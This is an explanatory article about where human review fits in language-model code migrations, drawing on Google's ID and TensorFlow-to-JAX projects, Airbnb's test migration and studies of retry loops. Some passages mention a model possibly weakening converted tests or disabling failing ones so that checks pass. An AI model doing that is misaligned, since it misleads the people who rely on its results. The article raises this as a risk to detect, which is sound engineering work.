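# Human checkpoints in code transformation by language models: what to automate, what to review and where to resume

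## Code transformation in steps and the places for a human check

A code transformation is a systematic change to existing code that should keep the program's behaviour or alter it in one specified way. Renaming a function in every file that uses it is a small example. Programmers call the change a migration when it moves software to another library, build system, data type, framework or programming language, and a large migration can take a company years. People used to make these changes by hand or with purpose-built scripts. Language models now make most of the edits in many of them, usually as agents, which are models that read and edit files and run tools over many turns. A human checkpoint is a point at which the work waits for a person to approve, correct, finish or reject it. Teams have put these checkpoints in quite different places.

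### One old call in a thousand files

Python programs have long fetched the current time in UTC with `datetime.utcnow()`, which returns a value with no time zone attached. Python programmers call such a value "naive" and one with a time zone "aware". *Stop using utcnow and utcfromtimestamp* (2019) explains that Python's designers meant naive values to be abstract and left each program to decide what they stood for. But many of Python's own date functions treat them as local time, so a naive UTC value can come out hours wrong. Since version 3.12, the call has triggered a warning that it is "scheduled for removal in a future version" (quoted in Manganiello, 2024, *Where's my time again*).

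Suppose a company has `datetime.utcnow()` in a thousand files. The call has two reasonable replacements, so a simple find-and-replace isn't enough. Sourcery's *Aware datetime For UTC*, a rule in an automated code-review tool, changes the call to `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, which alters the program's behaviour by returning an aware value (one with a time zone). A contributor to the Python forum thread *Why is datetime.utcnow deprecated* advises adding `.replace(tzinfo=None)` to remove the zone, so that the rest of the program receives the same kind of value as before. Either can be right, but mixing them is probably worse than using either one throughout, because Python raises an error when a program checks whether a naive time (one without a zone) comes before an aware one, and returns `False` without an error when it checks whether the two are equal.

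### The steps, and what a pass at each one means

The first step is to find every place that needs the change. A text search for `utcnow()` will miss code that passes the function along without calling it, such as `default=datetime.utcnow`, a common way to timestamp new database rows. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how Google handled this before language models. An index called Kythe maps the links between parts of the code, so an engineer can look up every caller of a function. Completeness matters because the usual later checks don't detect missed edits. An untouched file still parses and passes its tests until Python removes the old function.

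The next step is editing. Wright's rule of thumb is that automated tools are worth learning for more than 500 edits. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a language model that acts as a selector, choosing from a fixed list of valid operations that a conventional tool then carries out, from one that acts as a translator and rewrites the code itself. The translator is more flexible but needs more checking because, unlike a script, it may handle one file correctly and then change an identical file differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any workflow in which a model modifies code directly needs a validation process.

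The automated check that takes the least compute is parsing, which establishes that a file obeys the grammar of the language. It catches a missing bracket or a stray sentence of explanation from the model, but not much else. For example, `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` parses even in a file that never imports `timezone`.

A compiler for a language such as C++ or Java also checks that every name exists and that values have compatible types. Wright reports that these languages are much easier to change on a large scale, because the tools reject invalid edits before anyone runs a test. Python has no such step by default, so the missing import would go unnoticed until the line ran. A separate type checker would catch the missing import, but it would not distinguish between the two replacements, because a naive time and an aware time have the same type.

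Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the programmer expected. They can catch errors that no grammar or type rule covers. In *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python*, a developer describes replacing the old call with one that used `datetime.UTC`. The tests failed on every Python release before 3.11 because that name did not exist yet, but they passed on all versions with the longer `datetime.timezone.utc`. The tests caught the error because the developer ran them on all the supported versions.

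A login system, for example, might store the expiry time of each session in a database. Its test creates a session, reads it back and compares the expiry with the current time. After the edit, both values are timezone-aware and the test passes. In the live system, however, sessions created before the edit still have naive expiry times, without a time zone, and the first comparison raises an error. The test is correct, but it covers only newly created sessions. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends describing a passing test as evidence of tested behaviour, not as proof that the old and new programs are equivalent.

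Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often existing tests miss changes in behaviour. They had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs, ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, and compared the outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Of 3,538 rewrites that ran, 933 gave a different output at least once, and 202 of these (about 22%) passed all the existing tests. Having more tests did not help much, as the tests missed about the same share in the dataset with 21 per program as in the one with three. If every rewrite that matched its original also passed its tests, roughly 7% of the rewrites that passed had changed behaviour. The models were CodeLlama, GPT-4o and others of that generation, so the error rate is weak evidence about current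 ones. The share the tests missed depends more on the tests than on the model, though better models may well make subtler mistakes.

After the automated checks, the edits go out for review as a pull request, which must be approved before they join the main code. A reviewer can ask questions the checks don't cover, such as whether another program reads that database column, but may not do so. Wright found that project owners at Google trusted the engineers behind large changes too much and often gave the edits only a cursory look.

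Merging a pull request adds its changes to the main code. Engineers seldom merge a thousand files at once, because a change that touches more files is more likely to conflict with someone else's work, and a test failure is far easier to trace in 25 files than in 10,000. Google's tool Rosie therefore splits a large change by project and owner, and sends each piece separately through testing, review and merging. Each piece has to be safe to merge on its own, which depends on the choice of replacement. The zone-stripping version leaves every value unchanged, so the pieces can be merged in any order. With the aware version, a half-merged change can leave both naive and aware times in the same system. Even after the last piece is merged, engineers bring the old call back by copying old code, so Google flags new uses at review.

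The login error would go undetected until deployment, the last step, when merged code is released into live service. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) use the term feedback loop depth for how far an error can travel before it reaches the first check that can catch it.

### Three decisions

Any team that hands such a change to a model has to settle three things:

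1. which edits the model makes alone;
2. which edits a person reviews or writes;
3. from which saved state the work resumes after a failure.

The answer to the first question depends largely on how much the automated checks can establish. A person can add little when the old call only timestamps a line in a log and a test covers that line. But if the program compares the time with stored values, the checks are weak exactly where an error would do damage. A team needs some signal to sort its files this way, and a model's own confidence may not be a good one.

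The second decision includes the edits that the model fails to make. There will be some, and a person has to write them, which takes more time and knowledge than approving the model's edits. If the plan allows time only for approvals, the project will run short of time towards the end.

The question of where to resume gets less attention than it should. If file 640 fails its tests, the usual first response is a retry loop, in which the model attempts the same step again with the error message from the last attempt. That works if the fault is in the edit. But if the fault is in the choice of replacement, which somebody made before the first file, retrying won't fix it, and the 639 finished files may need redoing as well. A resumption point is a saved state from which work can restart. A team that keeps one for each step can go back exactly as far as the error requires instead of starting again.

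These decisions affect each other. Reviewing the replacement rule before any editing begins can keep the same mistake out of a thousand files, but the reviewer can't yet see the rule's consequences. They are all visible at the end, when fixing a mistake may mean discarding most of the work.

### What exactly a person approves

"A human approved it" can refer to at least five different things.

| What the person approves | In the example | What the approval leaves open |
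|---|---|---|
| A plan | Use aware times everywhere, and convert the stored ones first | Whether the edits follow the plan |
| A rule | Every `datetime.utcnow()` becomes `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` | Calls the rule misses, and files it does not suit |
| A single edit | One changed line | Whether the other 999 files agree with it |
| A finished pull request | Forty changed files and their test results | Behaviour that neither the edits nor the tests reveal |
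| A deployment | Release of the merged code to users | Whether each edit inside the release was right |

People were approving plans for code changes before coding agents existed. Wright describes a committee of about a dozen people at Google who reviewed each proposal for a large change, including its reasons and estimated size, before the author generated any edits. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that adds a similar step for agents. The developer reviews the assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished work must meet) before authorising the agent to start.

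When a conventional tool applies a rule, approving the rule is enough to approve every edit, because the tool does the same thing each time. A model given the instruction "replace the old call with the aware version" might depart from it in any of a thousand edits, so the edits still need checking after the instruction is approved. Even before models did this work, one "global approver" at Google took a middle way between approving only the rule and reading every edit. The approver used pattern-matching tools to approve the edits that looked as expected, and read only the odd ones.

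Reviewers can also approve single edits at different moments. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists three common arrangements. The agent may ask for permission before each consequential action, or act first and show the result before continuing. It may also run freely until it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. With a thousand files, the first arrangement would interrupt the reviewer a thousand times, and the last few hundred requests would probably get little thought.

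GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes deployment jobs that wait until a person approves or rejects them. A team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, but only one needs to approve. The team can also prevent whoever started the deployment from approving it.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) traced responsibility through nine events, from task assignment to deployment, in the documentation of four coding agents. For each check, they ask separately whether the software requires it before continuing and whether a person performs it. In Claude Code and Cursor, for example, plan approval blocks edits only in a mode that the user has chosen to enter. Farrag and Saber also treat review and approval as different events. An approval records that someone with authority performed an action, but not what that person read or understood.

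### Why the question has grown

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2026 he wrote in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75% of all new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall. He also wrote that agents and engineers working together had finished a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year before.

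The 75% is Google's own figure, and the post does not explain how Google counts. It may or may not include lines that an engineer half typed and a model completed. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, compare the figure with Satya Nadella's 2025 estimate of 20% to 30% for some Microsoft repositories, but caution that the two are not the same measurement. In October 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported that Pichai called the percentage no longer relevant and said that Google now tracks productivity and quality. The Hindustan Times headline *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* (2026) gives a newer, vaguer claim.

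The trend is clear enough, even if the measurement is not. The role of people is easier to misread. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that developers review the generated code, but Pichai wrote only that engineers approved it. Those engineers also have less information than reviewers used to have. Kainan and Hershman point out that commits, reviews and merge rules developed around a human author who stayed with the change and could answer questions about it later. An agent's session ends, so unless somebody has kept the log, a reviewer has nobody to ask why file 612 got the other replacement.

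## Google: sorting 32-bit identifier edits by confidence

Google Ads gives every user, merchant and campaign a numerical ID. Programmers originally declared many of these IDs as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of numbers. Nikolov and Taneja explained in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (2024) that switching to 64-bit integers is difficult because tens of thousands of places in thousands of files use these IDs, often as plain numbers that are hard to search for. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), Ziftci, Kim and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by hand that took around two years for one ID. They also report on 39 such migrations that three developers carried out in twelve months with the help of a language model.

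### A constant that compiles either way

Ziftci and colleagues explain the work with an invented toy shop. Its schema, the file that declares what each record contains, gives every toy a 32-bit `toy_id`. Once a developer changes the type there to 64 bits, the shop's Java code needs these edits:

| Line | Code | Edit needed | Compiles without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `final int toyId = toy.getToyId();` | `int` becomes `long`, Java's 64-bit type | No |
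| 13 | `firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)` | 31 becomes 63 | Yes |
| 27 | `.setToyId(-5)`, in a test | A negative ID too large for 32 bits | Yes |
| 36–37 | Two lines of a test that compute an ID below 1,000 | An ID too large for 32 bits | Yes |

Line 5 is easy to catch, because Java doesn't allow a 64-bit value in a 32-bit variable. Line 13 is the dangerous one. The shop marks toys produced after 2024 with a 1 in the first bit of the ID, and the program reads that bit by shifting the number 31 places to the right. In a 64-bit number the shift has to be 63 places. The function `firstBitIsOne` already accepts 64-bit numbers, so the code compiles with 31 as well, but it then reads a bit in the middle of the number. Toy 3,000,000,000 happens to have a 1 there and would get a "new" badge whatever its age. (The listing is only a sketch. In real Java, shifting a negative ID that far gives −1, so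 the program's comparison with 1 would fail even before the migration.)

The existing tests can't expose the error, because an ID that fits in 32 bits, such as −5, gives the same result with a shift of 31 as with a shift of 63. Only a test with a larger ID can, which is a good reason to change the test values along with the code.

### Finding and sorting the places

The search starts from the field in the schema. Kythe, Google's code index, lists every place that refers to `toy_id` directly, then every place that refers to those places, and so on up to a distance of five. In the toy shop, lines 5, 13, 27 and 39 are direct references. Line 39 passes the test's ID to the toy, but the number comes from line 37, at distance two, and line 36, at distance three.

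Searching beyond the limit of five made the list long and added few relevant places. The limit means the search can miss some places, and Ziftci and colleagues relied on the owning teams' tests, and sometimes on a slow release, to reveal them. Within the limit, they preferred to include too much, so the list also contains lines such as 2, 12, 25 and 35, which only define functions or tests that use the ID somewhere inside.

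The system then sorts the list into four categories, using fixed rules such as text patterns:

- Not-migrated: a rule establishes with full confidence that the place still needs the change. On line 27, a rule reads the value −5 and finds that it fits in 32 bits.
- Irrelevant: a rule establishes with full confidence that the place needs no change. The definitions of classes and functions go here, as do tests whose IDs are already large enough.
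- Relevant: the place refers to the ID, but no rule settles whether it needs an edit. Lines 13 and 39 go here.
- Left-over: the place fits none of the other categories, so a developer investigates and records a decision in the system's configuration. The next run moves the place to not-migrated or irrelevant.

The model edits the not-migrated and relevant places. Developers spend their attention on the left-over ones.

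People wrote the rules that assign each line a confidence level, so the sorting doesn't depend on the model rating its own work, and anyone can read a rule to see why it classified a line as it did. Ziftci and colleagues don't report how often the rules were wrong. A mistake probably does the most harm in the irrelevant category, because nothing prompts the model or a developer to check those places again.

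The system runs every night and updates the list from the edits that developers have merged. After a failure or a two-week break, developers can therefore resume from the current state of the codebase and continue with whatever is still on the list.

### Six checks, cheapest first

The study used a version of Gemini that Google had trained further on its own code. The model received the whole file, an English instruction and the suggested line numbers, and it could also edit other lines. This matters in the toy shop's test, where the search points to line 39 but the edits belong on lines 36 and 37. Ziftci and colleagues considered finding the exact lines with data-flow analysis, which traces where each value comes from, but judged it too demanding for code that thousands of people had written in different styles.

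The instruction asked for a 64-bit `toy_id` and for test IDs above 10,000,000,000. It didn't mention bit shifts, so the model had to work out the 63 for itself. The system made three attempts at each file and chose at random among the successful ones. The checks ran in this order:

1. Completion. The model has to return an answer. It may fail to because the server is down, the computing quota has run out or the file is too long.
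2. Whitespace. The edit has to change more than the spacing.
3. Syntax tree. A parser turns the file into a tree that represents its structure. The file fails if it doesn't parse, or if the new tree is identical to the old one.
4. Need. The model receives the file as it was before and after the edit and answers whether the change was necessary. If the answer is "No", the file fails.
5. Build. The changed file must not break compilation.
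6. Tests. The changed file must not cause a regression test to fail.

A file that fails any check skips the rest and goes to a developer. A file has to pass all six checks, so their order doesn't affect which files get through, but it saves computing because the system never compiles a file in which the model changed only whitespace. Nikolov and Taneja's earlier account also included an optional retry loop after a failed build or test.

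When a model is asked whether its own edit was necessary, a wrong answer does little harm. A developer makes the edit by hand after a wrong "No", and the file still has to build and pass its tests after a wrong "Yes".

A missed 63 could get past every automated check and the developer's review. Suppose the model corrects line 5 but not line 13. The new file parses, differs from the old one, contains a necessary change, compiles, and passes any test that uses only small IDs. The developer then sees only the edited lines highlighted, so line 13 doesn't stand out. The best protection is probably the sorted list, which includes line 13 whether or not the model edits it.

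Two human checkpoints follow the automated checks. The developer running the migration groups the files into code changes (Google's equivalent of pull requests), inspects each one and corrects it where necessary. The owners of the code then review each change and decide whether to accept it.

### Who made the edits

| Who made the code change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 35.97% |
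| The model, then people | 229 | 38.48% |
| People alone | 152 | 25.55% |
| Total | 595 | 100% |

The model generated 443 of the 595 changes, and people edited 229 of those 443, or about 52%. A change can contain many files, and correcting one character in one of them puts the whole change in the second row, so the 52% doesn't measure how much of the model's work was wrong.

The code's owners also reviewed every change, with 306 reviewers across 149 teams. These reviewers averaged roughly two changes each, while two of the three developers each handled more than 250. The developers could probably spot an unusual edit more easily, while the owners probably knew more about what else depended on the code.

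Ziftci and colleagues also counted edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For a change that began with the model, they credited the model with the distance from the old file to the model's version, and people with the distance from that version to the final one. By this measure the model made 64,996 of 93,574 edits, or 69.46%.

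The measure is a rough guide to effort, as Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge. Changing 31 to 63 counts as two edits, while changing a test ID from `1` to `10000000001L`, as the instruction asks, counts as eleven, although it takes no thought. If the model adds a useless comment and a developer deletes it, both get credit, so 69.46% isn't the model's share of the finished code. The measure also excludes the time developers spend reading correct changes.

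The developers estimated that the system halved the total time spent on a migration compared with their earlier manual work. Nobody timed the work, and the same developers had helped to shape the system with their feedback. Ziftci and colleagues note that the model's share of the edits is consistent with the estimate, but that share is measured in characters, which is poor evidence of time saved. Nikolov and Taneja had already reported the same 50% reduction in 2024, also based on the engineers' own reports, and stated that the model wrote 80% of the code modifications.

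### Why some work fell to people

Some files were too long for the model to process at once, so they failed the completion check and a developer edited them. The model also handled Dart worse than Java, C++ or Python, because its training data included too little Dart code. In other files it only reformatted the code, added comments or made irrelevant changes.

Other work went to people for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. If a team's tests were already failing, the system rejected even a correct edit, and a developer had to ask the owners to fix the tests first. Some tests compare a program's output with a stored copy of the expected output, and updating that copy required special tools that the system couldn't run. The developers also edited more by hand while learning to use the system, and they started with the smallest migrations. This partly explains why the model's share was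 low for some tiny migrations but reached 71.80% for the largest.

The manual changes therefore included both hard edits and easy ones that something else had blocked, so a team planning its own migration can't take 25.55% as the proportion of changes that are too difficult for a model. The figure is also old. Ziftci and colleagues used one version of the model throughout, and note that later versions of Gemini accept much longer files. Google has since trained a newer model on its internal code and uses it for migrations. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with ordinary Gemini in a blind trial with 29,000 developers. With the newer model, developers needed 23% fewer iterations per turn, and about 17% more of the model's code survived. The trial covered general programming, so we can only guess that the migration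 figures would be better today.

### Two slow roll-outs

For most IDs, the work ended when the last change was merged. Two of the 39, ID-30 and ID-32 in the paper, each affected around 400 files and potentially the systems of several teams. The code owners released these changes slowly and watched for adverse effects. The migration system did not support this step.

These edits need caution because programs with different versions of the schema may exchange data. The toy shop's schema uses Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured records. The format's *Language Guide (proto 3)* classes a change from 32 to 64 bits as only conditionally safe. A program with the old schema can still read a record from a program with the new one, but it keeps only the last 32 bits of the number. If someone creates toy 4,294,967,301, the old program reads toy 5. The guide advises writing only IDs that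 fit in 32 bits until every program has the new schema. A reviewer can't tell from a code change whether every program has it, because that depends on which versions other teams are running that day.

### Models together with syntax-tree tools

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), an experience report by several of the same engineers, also covers moves to a newer testing framework and a newer time library. It recommends combining language models with tools that work on syntax trees. In the ID migration, for example, Kythe and the parser give the same answer every time and need little computation, but somebody would have to write a rule for every way a programmer might use an ID. The model can handle varied uses without those rules. In one of Ziftci and colleagues' examples, it changed an ID both in a line of Java and in a database query that the test stored as text.

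The report also warns that people sometimes had to revert the model's edits, and that review and roll-out became bottlenecks. It found that migrations often don't need a model to plan them. For the IDs, the sorted list already provided most of the plan, since the model could edit each file more or less separately.

### From TensorFlow to JAX

Planning mattered much more in a later Google project to move thousands of machine-learning models from one framework, TensorFlow, to another, JAX. In May, Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) identified this project in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* as the source of the sixfold speed-up in Google's April post.

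A TensorFlow layer keeps track of its own state, whereas JAX code has to pass state in and out explicitly, so converting from one to the other changes the program's structure. Default settings can also differ. Both frameworks offer batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a model and uses a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The constant defaults to 0.001 in TensorFlow and 0.00001 in Flax, the JAX library that Google uses. If nobody overrides the Flax default, the converted code builds and runs but computes slightly different numbers.

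*A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, describes a system of three agents. The planner uses Kythe to find a model's dependencies and orders the work so that each part comes after the parts it needs. Each step should leave code that builds, and has a completion condition. People can check the plan for omissions. The orchestrator passes the steps to the coder a few at a time and decides whether to retry, skip or abort when one fails. It also saves its progress so that a long migration can resume after an interruption. The coder writes, builds and tests the code.

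Nikolov and colleagues tried the system on six YouTube models. For each one, people wrote a checklist of what the finished model must contain. A separate judge agent marked the new code against the checklist without seeing the original code, but it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the same language model that had written the new code. The full system satisfied 95% and 82% of the checklist on the two smallest models but only 65% and 59% on the two largest, so experts still had a good deal to add. On the model where the full system scored 65%, a single agent with no planner and no special instructions scored only 9%. All the migrated code built successfully, so a successful build doesn't show that a migration is complete. Nikolov and colleagues stress that even a perfect checklist score wouldn't show that the code was correct.

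Rogers and Ranganathan describe a numerical check of each layer's correctness. It uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the difference between the old layer's output and the new one's. The largest difference found estimates how far apart the outputs can get. They call this "mathematically verifying functional equivalence", which seems too strong. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and miss a larger difference elsewhere, so a small result is good evidence that the layers agree but doesn't prove it.

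The technical paper, published two months earlier, doesn't mention this search and is more cautious about numerical comparison. Nikolov and colleagues found it hard to use as their main measure because copying the trained values from one framework to the other can be as difficult as the migration itself, and small differences in output don't always mean that something is wrong. The team told the coder agents to write and run their own equivalence tests, which helped find other errors even when the tests didn't fully pass.

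The reported speed-up of 6.4 to 8 times comes from two models. Migrating one took an expert about 16 hours by hand and about 2 with the system. The other took about 32 hours by hand and 5 with the system. The shorter times cover an expert's review and repair of the generated code until the model could be trained and matched the quality of the manual version. These may be the same two models whose finished migrations Google used to write the agents' instructions, which would inflate the speed-up. For small open-source models, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because reading the generated code took a fixed amount of time and there was little manual work to save.

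Rogers and Ranganathan describe cutting several months of an engineer's work to a few weeks, followed by expert review. Several months is far longer than 32 hours, perhaps because a full migration also includes data loading, training and debugging, while the paper by Nikolov and colleagues measured only the coding. Many of the migrated models had not yet gone into service when they wrote it, and they say their results don't account for subtle errors that might appear in service.

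*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes a workflow for moving models from the TensorFlow framework to PyTorch, with a later and more demanding check. Its system copies the trained values across, runs the migrated model, then trains it at full scale and evaluates the result. This takes much more computing than a checklist, but it can catch a wrong constant that a checklist leaves out.

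## Airbnb: recording each file's step and resuming there

Google's system searches the codebase every night to find the remaining work, whereas Airbnb kept a record inside each file. In 2024 Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files from the Enzyme testing library to React Testing Library. Its engineers had expected the job to take a year and a half by hand, but they finished it in six weeks. *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, March 2025) is the main account.

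### Converting the tests themselves

Airbnb builds its web pages with React, which assembles a page from components such as buttons and menus. Enzyme lets a test look inside a component. For example, a test might click on a menu and check that an internal variable called `isOpen` has become true. React Testing Library encourages programmers to test what a user would see, such as the menu's items appearing on the page. Converting a test therefore means deciding which visible result the internal variable stands for. Airbnb had used React Testing Library for all new tests since 2020, but it couldn't delete the old Enzyme tests without leaving significant parts of the code untested.

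Existing tests provide a partly independent check when a model edits a program, but here the model was editing the tests themselves, so a pass is weaker evidence that the edit is correct. For example, a converted test that checks only that the menu exists will pass even if the menu doesn't open.

Covey-Brandt reports that the migration kept the original intent of the tests and the overall code coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Coverage wouldn't expose the weakened menu test, because that test runs the same code as before. The post doesn't explain how the team checked intent. One good way would be to break the menu on purpose and see whether the new test fails.

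### Four steps and a status comment

Each file went through four steps:

1. Convert. The model rewrites the test for the new library.
2. Fix tests. Jest, the program that runs the tests, reports failures and the model corrects them.
3. Fix lint. ESLint reports style violations and common mistakes.
4. Fix types. The TypeScript compiler reports values of the wrong type.

A file advanced only after passing the check for its current step. If it failed, the system gave the model the errors and the latest version of the file and had it try again, up to a limit the engineers could set. Most files of simple or medium complexity passed within ten attempts. Covey-Brandt calls this retrying "brute force" and found that it improved results more than rewording the prompt did. Because each file moved through the steps separately, the system could work on hundreds at once.

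Harder files needed more context, so the prompts grew to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and included up to 50 related files, such as the component under test and other tests by the same team. Choosing the right files mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

The first bulk run completed 75% of the files in four hours. InfoQ's *How Airbnb Used LLMs to Accelerate Test Migration* gives ten attempts as the limit for that run. Nearly 900 files remained. To see where each one was stuck, the engineers had the system write a status comment into every file. In the published example, the conversion is done, eight of ten tests pass, and the lint and type checks are still pending. A second tool reran only the files stuck at a named step. For example, `llm-bulk-migration --step=fix-jest --match=project-abc/**` selects the files in one project that are stuck on their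 tests.

A plain list of 900 failures would have been much less useful. A file that passes eight of its ten tests probably has two local problems, while a file that passes none may have a broken import or faulty set-up. The comment also counts skipped tests, so an engineer could notice if the model had disabled a failing test.

But a written record can go out of date. If fixing a lint error breaks a test that passed earlier, the comment will still show the test step as complete until something updates it. Google's nightly search avoids this by building its list from the code itself. A team that uses status comments should run all the checks again at the end.

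### Sample, tune, sweep

The engineers then worked through the remaining files in a cycle that they called "sample, tune, sweep":

1. Run all the remaining files and look for common problems.
2. Choose five to ten files that share one problem.
3. Change the prompts or scripts to deal with it.
4. Rerun those files to see whether the change worked.
5. Rerun everything that is left.

After four days of this, 97% of the files were complete. People finished the remaining files, just under 100, by hand in another week.

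The human checkpoint in this cycle is a review of the method. An engineer who reads five failures and corrects the prompt may unblock dozens of files without correcting each one. Testing each change on a small sample also limits the damage from a bad change. But the engineers judged the sample by the same automated checks, so a change that led the model to write weaker tests could have looked like an improvement. It would be worth reading a few newly passing files as well as the failing ones.

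### When to stop retrying

By the end, Airbnb's system had retried many of the difficult files between 50 and 100 times. The team stopped because automation seemed to have reached its limit. Other evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes much earlier, at least when only the error message changes between attempts.

In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) measured this on refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They had a model called StarCoder2 refactor code from 10,000 pairs of methods and tests in ten open-source Java projects. At first, 68.4% of the results passed their tests. Scripted repairs, such as restoring a deleted import or adding a missing bracket, raised this to 80.3% without using a model. The remaining failures went into a retry loop in which GPT-4o explained each failure and StarCoder2 tried again. The pass rate rose to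 85.1% after one round, 87.8% after two, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten. The scripted repairs therefore raised the pass rate more than the first three rounds of retries combined.

The paper also reports results by round for several versions of the loop. The best version reached a final pass rate of 94.2%. The last column below, calculated from its results, shows how quickly a file's chance of passing falls as it keeps failing.

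| Round | Failures repaired so far | Share of the remaining failures repaired in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | 24% |
| 2 | 38.0% | 18% |
| 3 | 47.8% | 16% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 12% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 8% |
| 10 | 70.8% | 1% |

StarCoder2 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones would surely start from a higher pass rate. But the shape of the curve seems to be common. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran existing repair tools with three low-cost models for up to ten rounds. Most of the gain came in the first three or four rounds, and improvements fell to almost nothing shortly after rounds five to seven. For translation between programming languages, the first round raised the number of completed tasks by 31.7% and the second by only 1.5%. Bloomberg's pipelines make at most three repair attempts after a failed check, according to Corchero and colleagues.

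No fixed number of attempts suits every file. In *How Many Tries Does It Take? (2026)*, a small Llama model solved one problem on its fourth attempt but failed another on all five.

There are two plausible reasons why later retries do worse, and they call for different responses. One is that the easy files pass early, so later rounds contain only hard ones. The other is that the model gets worse at a file after failing on it. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) describes this second effect mathematically for a task that needs T tool calls and fails if any of them fails. If each call has an error rate of ε₀, a clean attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε₀)^T. After a failure, the model's earlier mistakes remain in the text it reads, and the error rate rises to ε₁. With ten calls, a rise from 2% to 5% would cut the chance of success from 82% to 60%. The paper assumes this higher error rate, however,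 so the formula can't establish how large the effect is.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted an exponential curve to repeated repairs by 17 older models:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, E₀ is the starting value and λ is the rate of decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was about 0.46, so effectiveness halved every one and a half attempts. Adnan and Kuhn recommend clearing the conversation at a chosen point on this curve and starting again. That makes sense if the old conversation is causing the failures. A fresh start will help less if the remaining problems are harder, and we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right.

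A more recent experiment points towards selection. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real Python bugs, restored the original files and had the model try again, with or without a record of the failure. A plain retry fixed 29.8%. Adding a transcript, a written lesson or a digest of the test results raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Success depended much more on the bug than on the record, since all five kinds of retry failed in 63 of the 181 cases and succeeded in 17.

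Better information does help. In RefactorAssist, a loop that showed the model only its own edits repaired 23.6% of the failures in ten rounds. Adding the error log and GPT-4o's explanation repaired slightly more in a single round. This fits Airbnb's experience that a better prompt could advance files that had been stuck for many attempts. The two projects differ in which information helped, since retrieving more of the codebase gave RefactorAssist no significant benefit. This isn't too surprising, because its changes were confined to single methods and classes, whereas an Airbnb test depended on the component and on the team's habits.

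A plain retry cost about two cents in the study by Ye and colleagues, but every attempt is another chance for a wrong edit to pass an imperfect check. If 1% of the attempts at a hard file produce such an edit, and no correct one comes first, the chance of accepting a wrong edit is about 3% after three attempts and almost 40% after fifty. Cordeiro and colleagues had a similar worry, and capped their loop at ten rounds partly to keep the code from drifting away from its original purpose.

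A reasonable policy is to allow about three to five attempts, then change something, such as the prompt, context or starting point, before trying again. If a sample of the stuck files shows no common problem, a person should probably take them over. Recording the number of attempts in the status comment would also help, because a file that passed on attempt 60 needs closer review than one that passed on the first.

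### Four places to resume

Airbnb's retry loop always continued from the latest failing version of a file. If a file has passed its tests and lint check but keeps failing the type check, the next attempt could start from any of four places.

| Resume from | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The failing version | The error is local, such as one wrong type | The model keeps building on a bad decision |
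| The last passing step: the file as it left the lint check | Recent attempts have made the file worse | The earlier checks missed the real mistake |
| An earlier step: the file as first converted | The test fixes introduced the problem | Somebody has to work out which step was at fault |
| The start: the original Enzyme test | The conversion or the instruction was wrong | Correct work is lost |

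A status comment is enough for the first option, because it records which step to run next. The other three need a saved copy of the file from each point, which version control can provide.

Keeping more of the work is often not better. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared fresh attempts with attempts that resumed from a saved state. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-cost model, on five programming tasks, with five runs per task and the same budget of a million tokens per run. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of the 25 runs, while resumed attempts succeeded in only 6. One author works at Daytona, which makes the software that saved the states, so the company had no obvious reason to want this result.

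Part of the gap arose because the first attempt used up some of the token budget, leaving less for the resumed attempts. A new agent also had to rediscover how the project worked. In one case a resumed attempt used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh one needed about 90,000. The most relevant problem for code migration is that wrong decisions were "sticky". If the saved files contained a plausible but incorrect solution, the next agent usually edited around it instead of questioning it.

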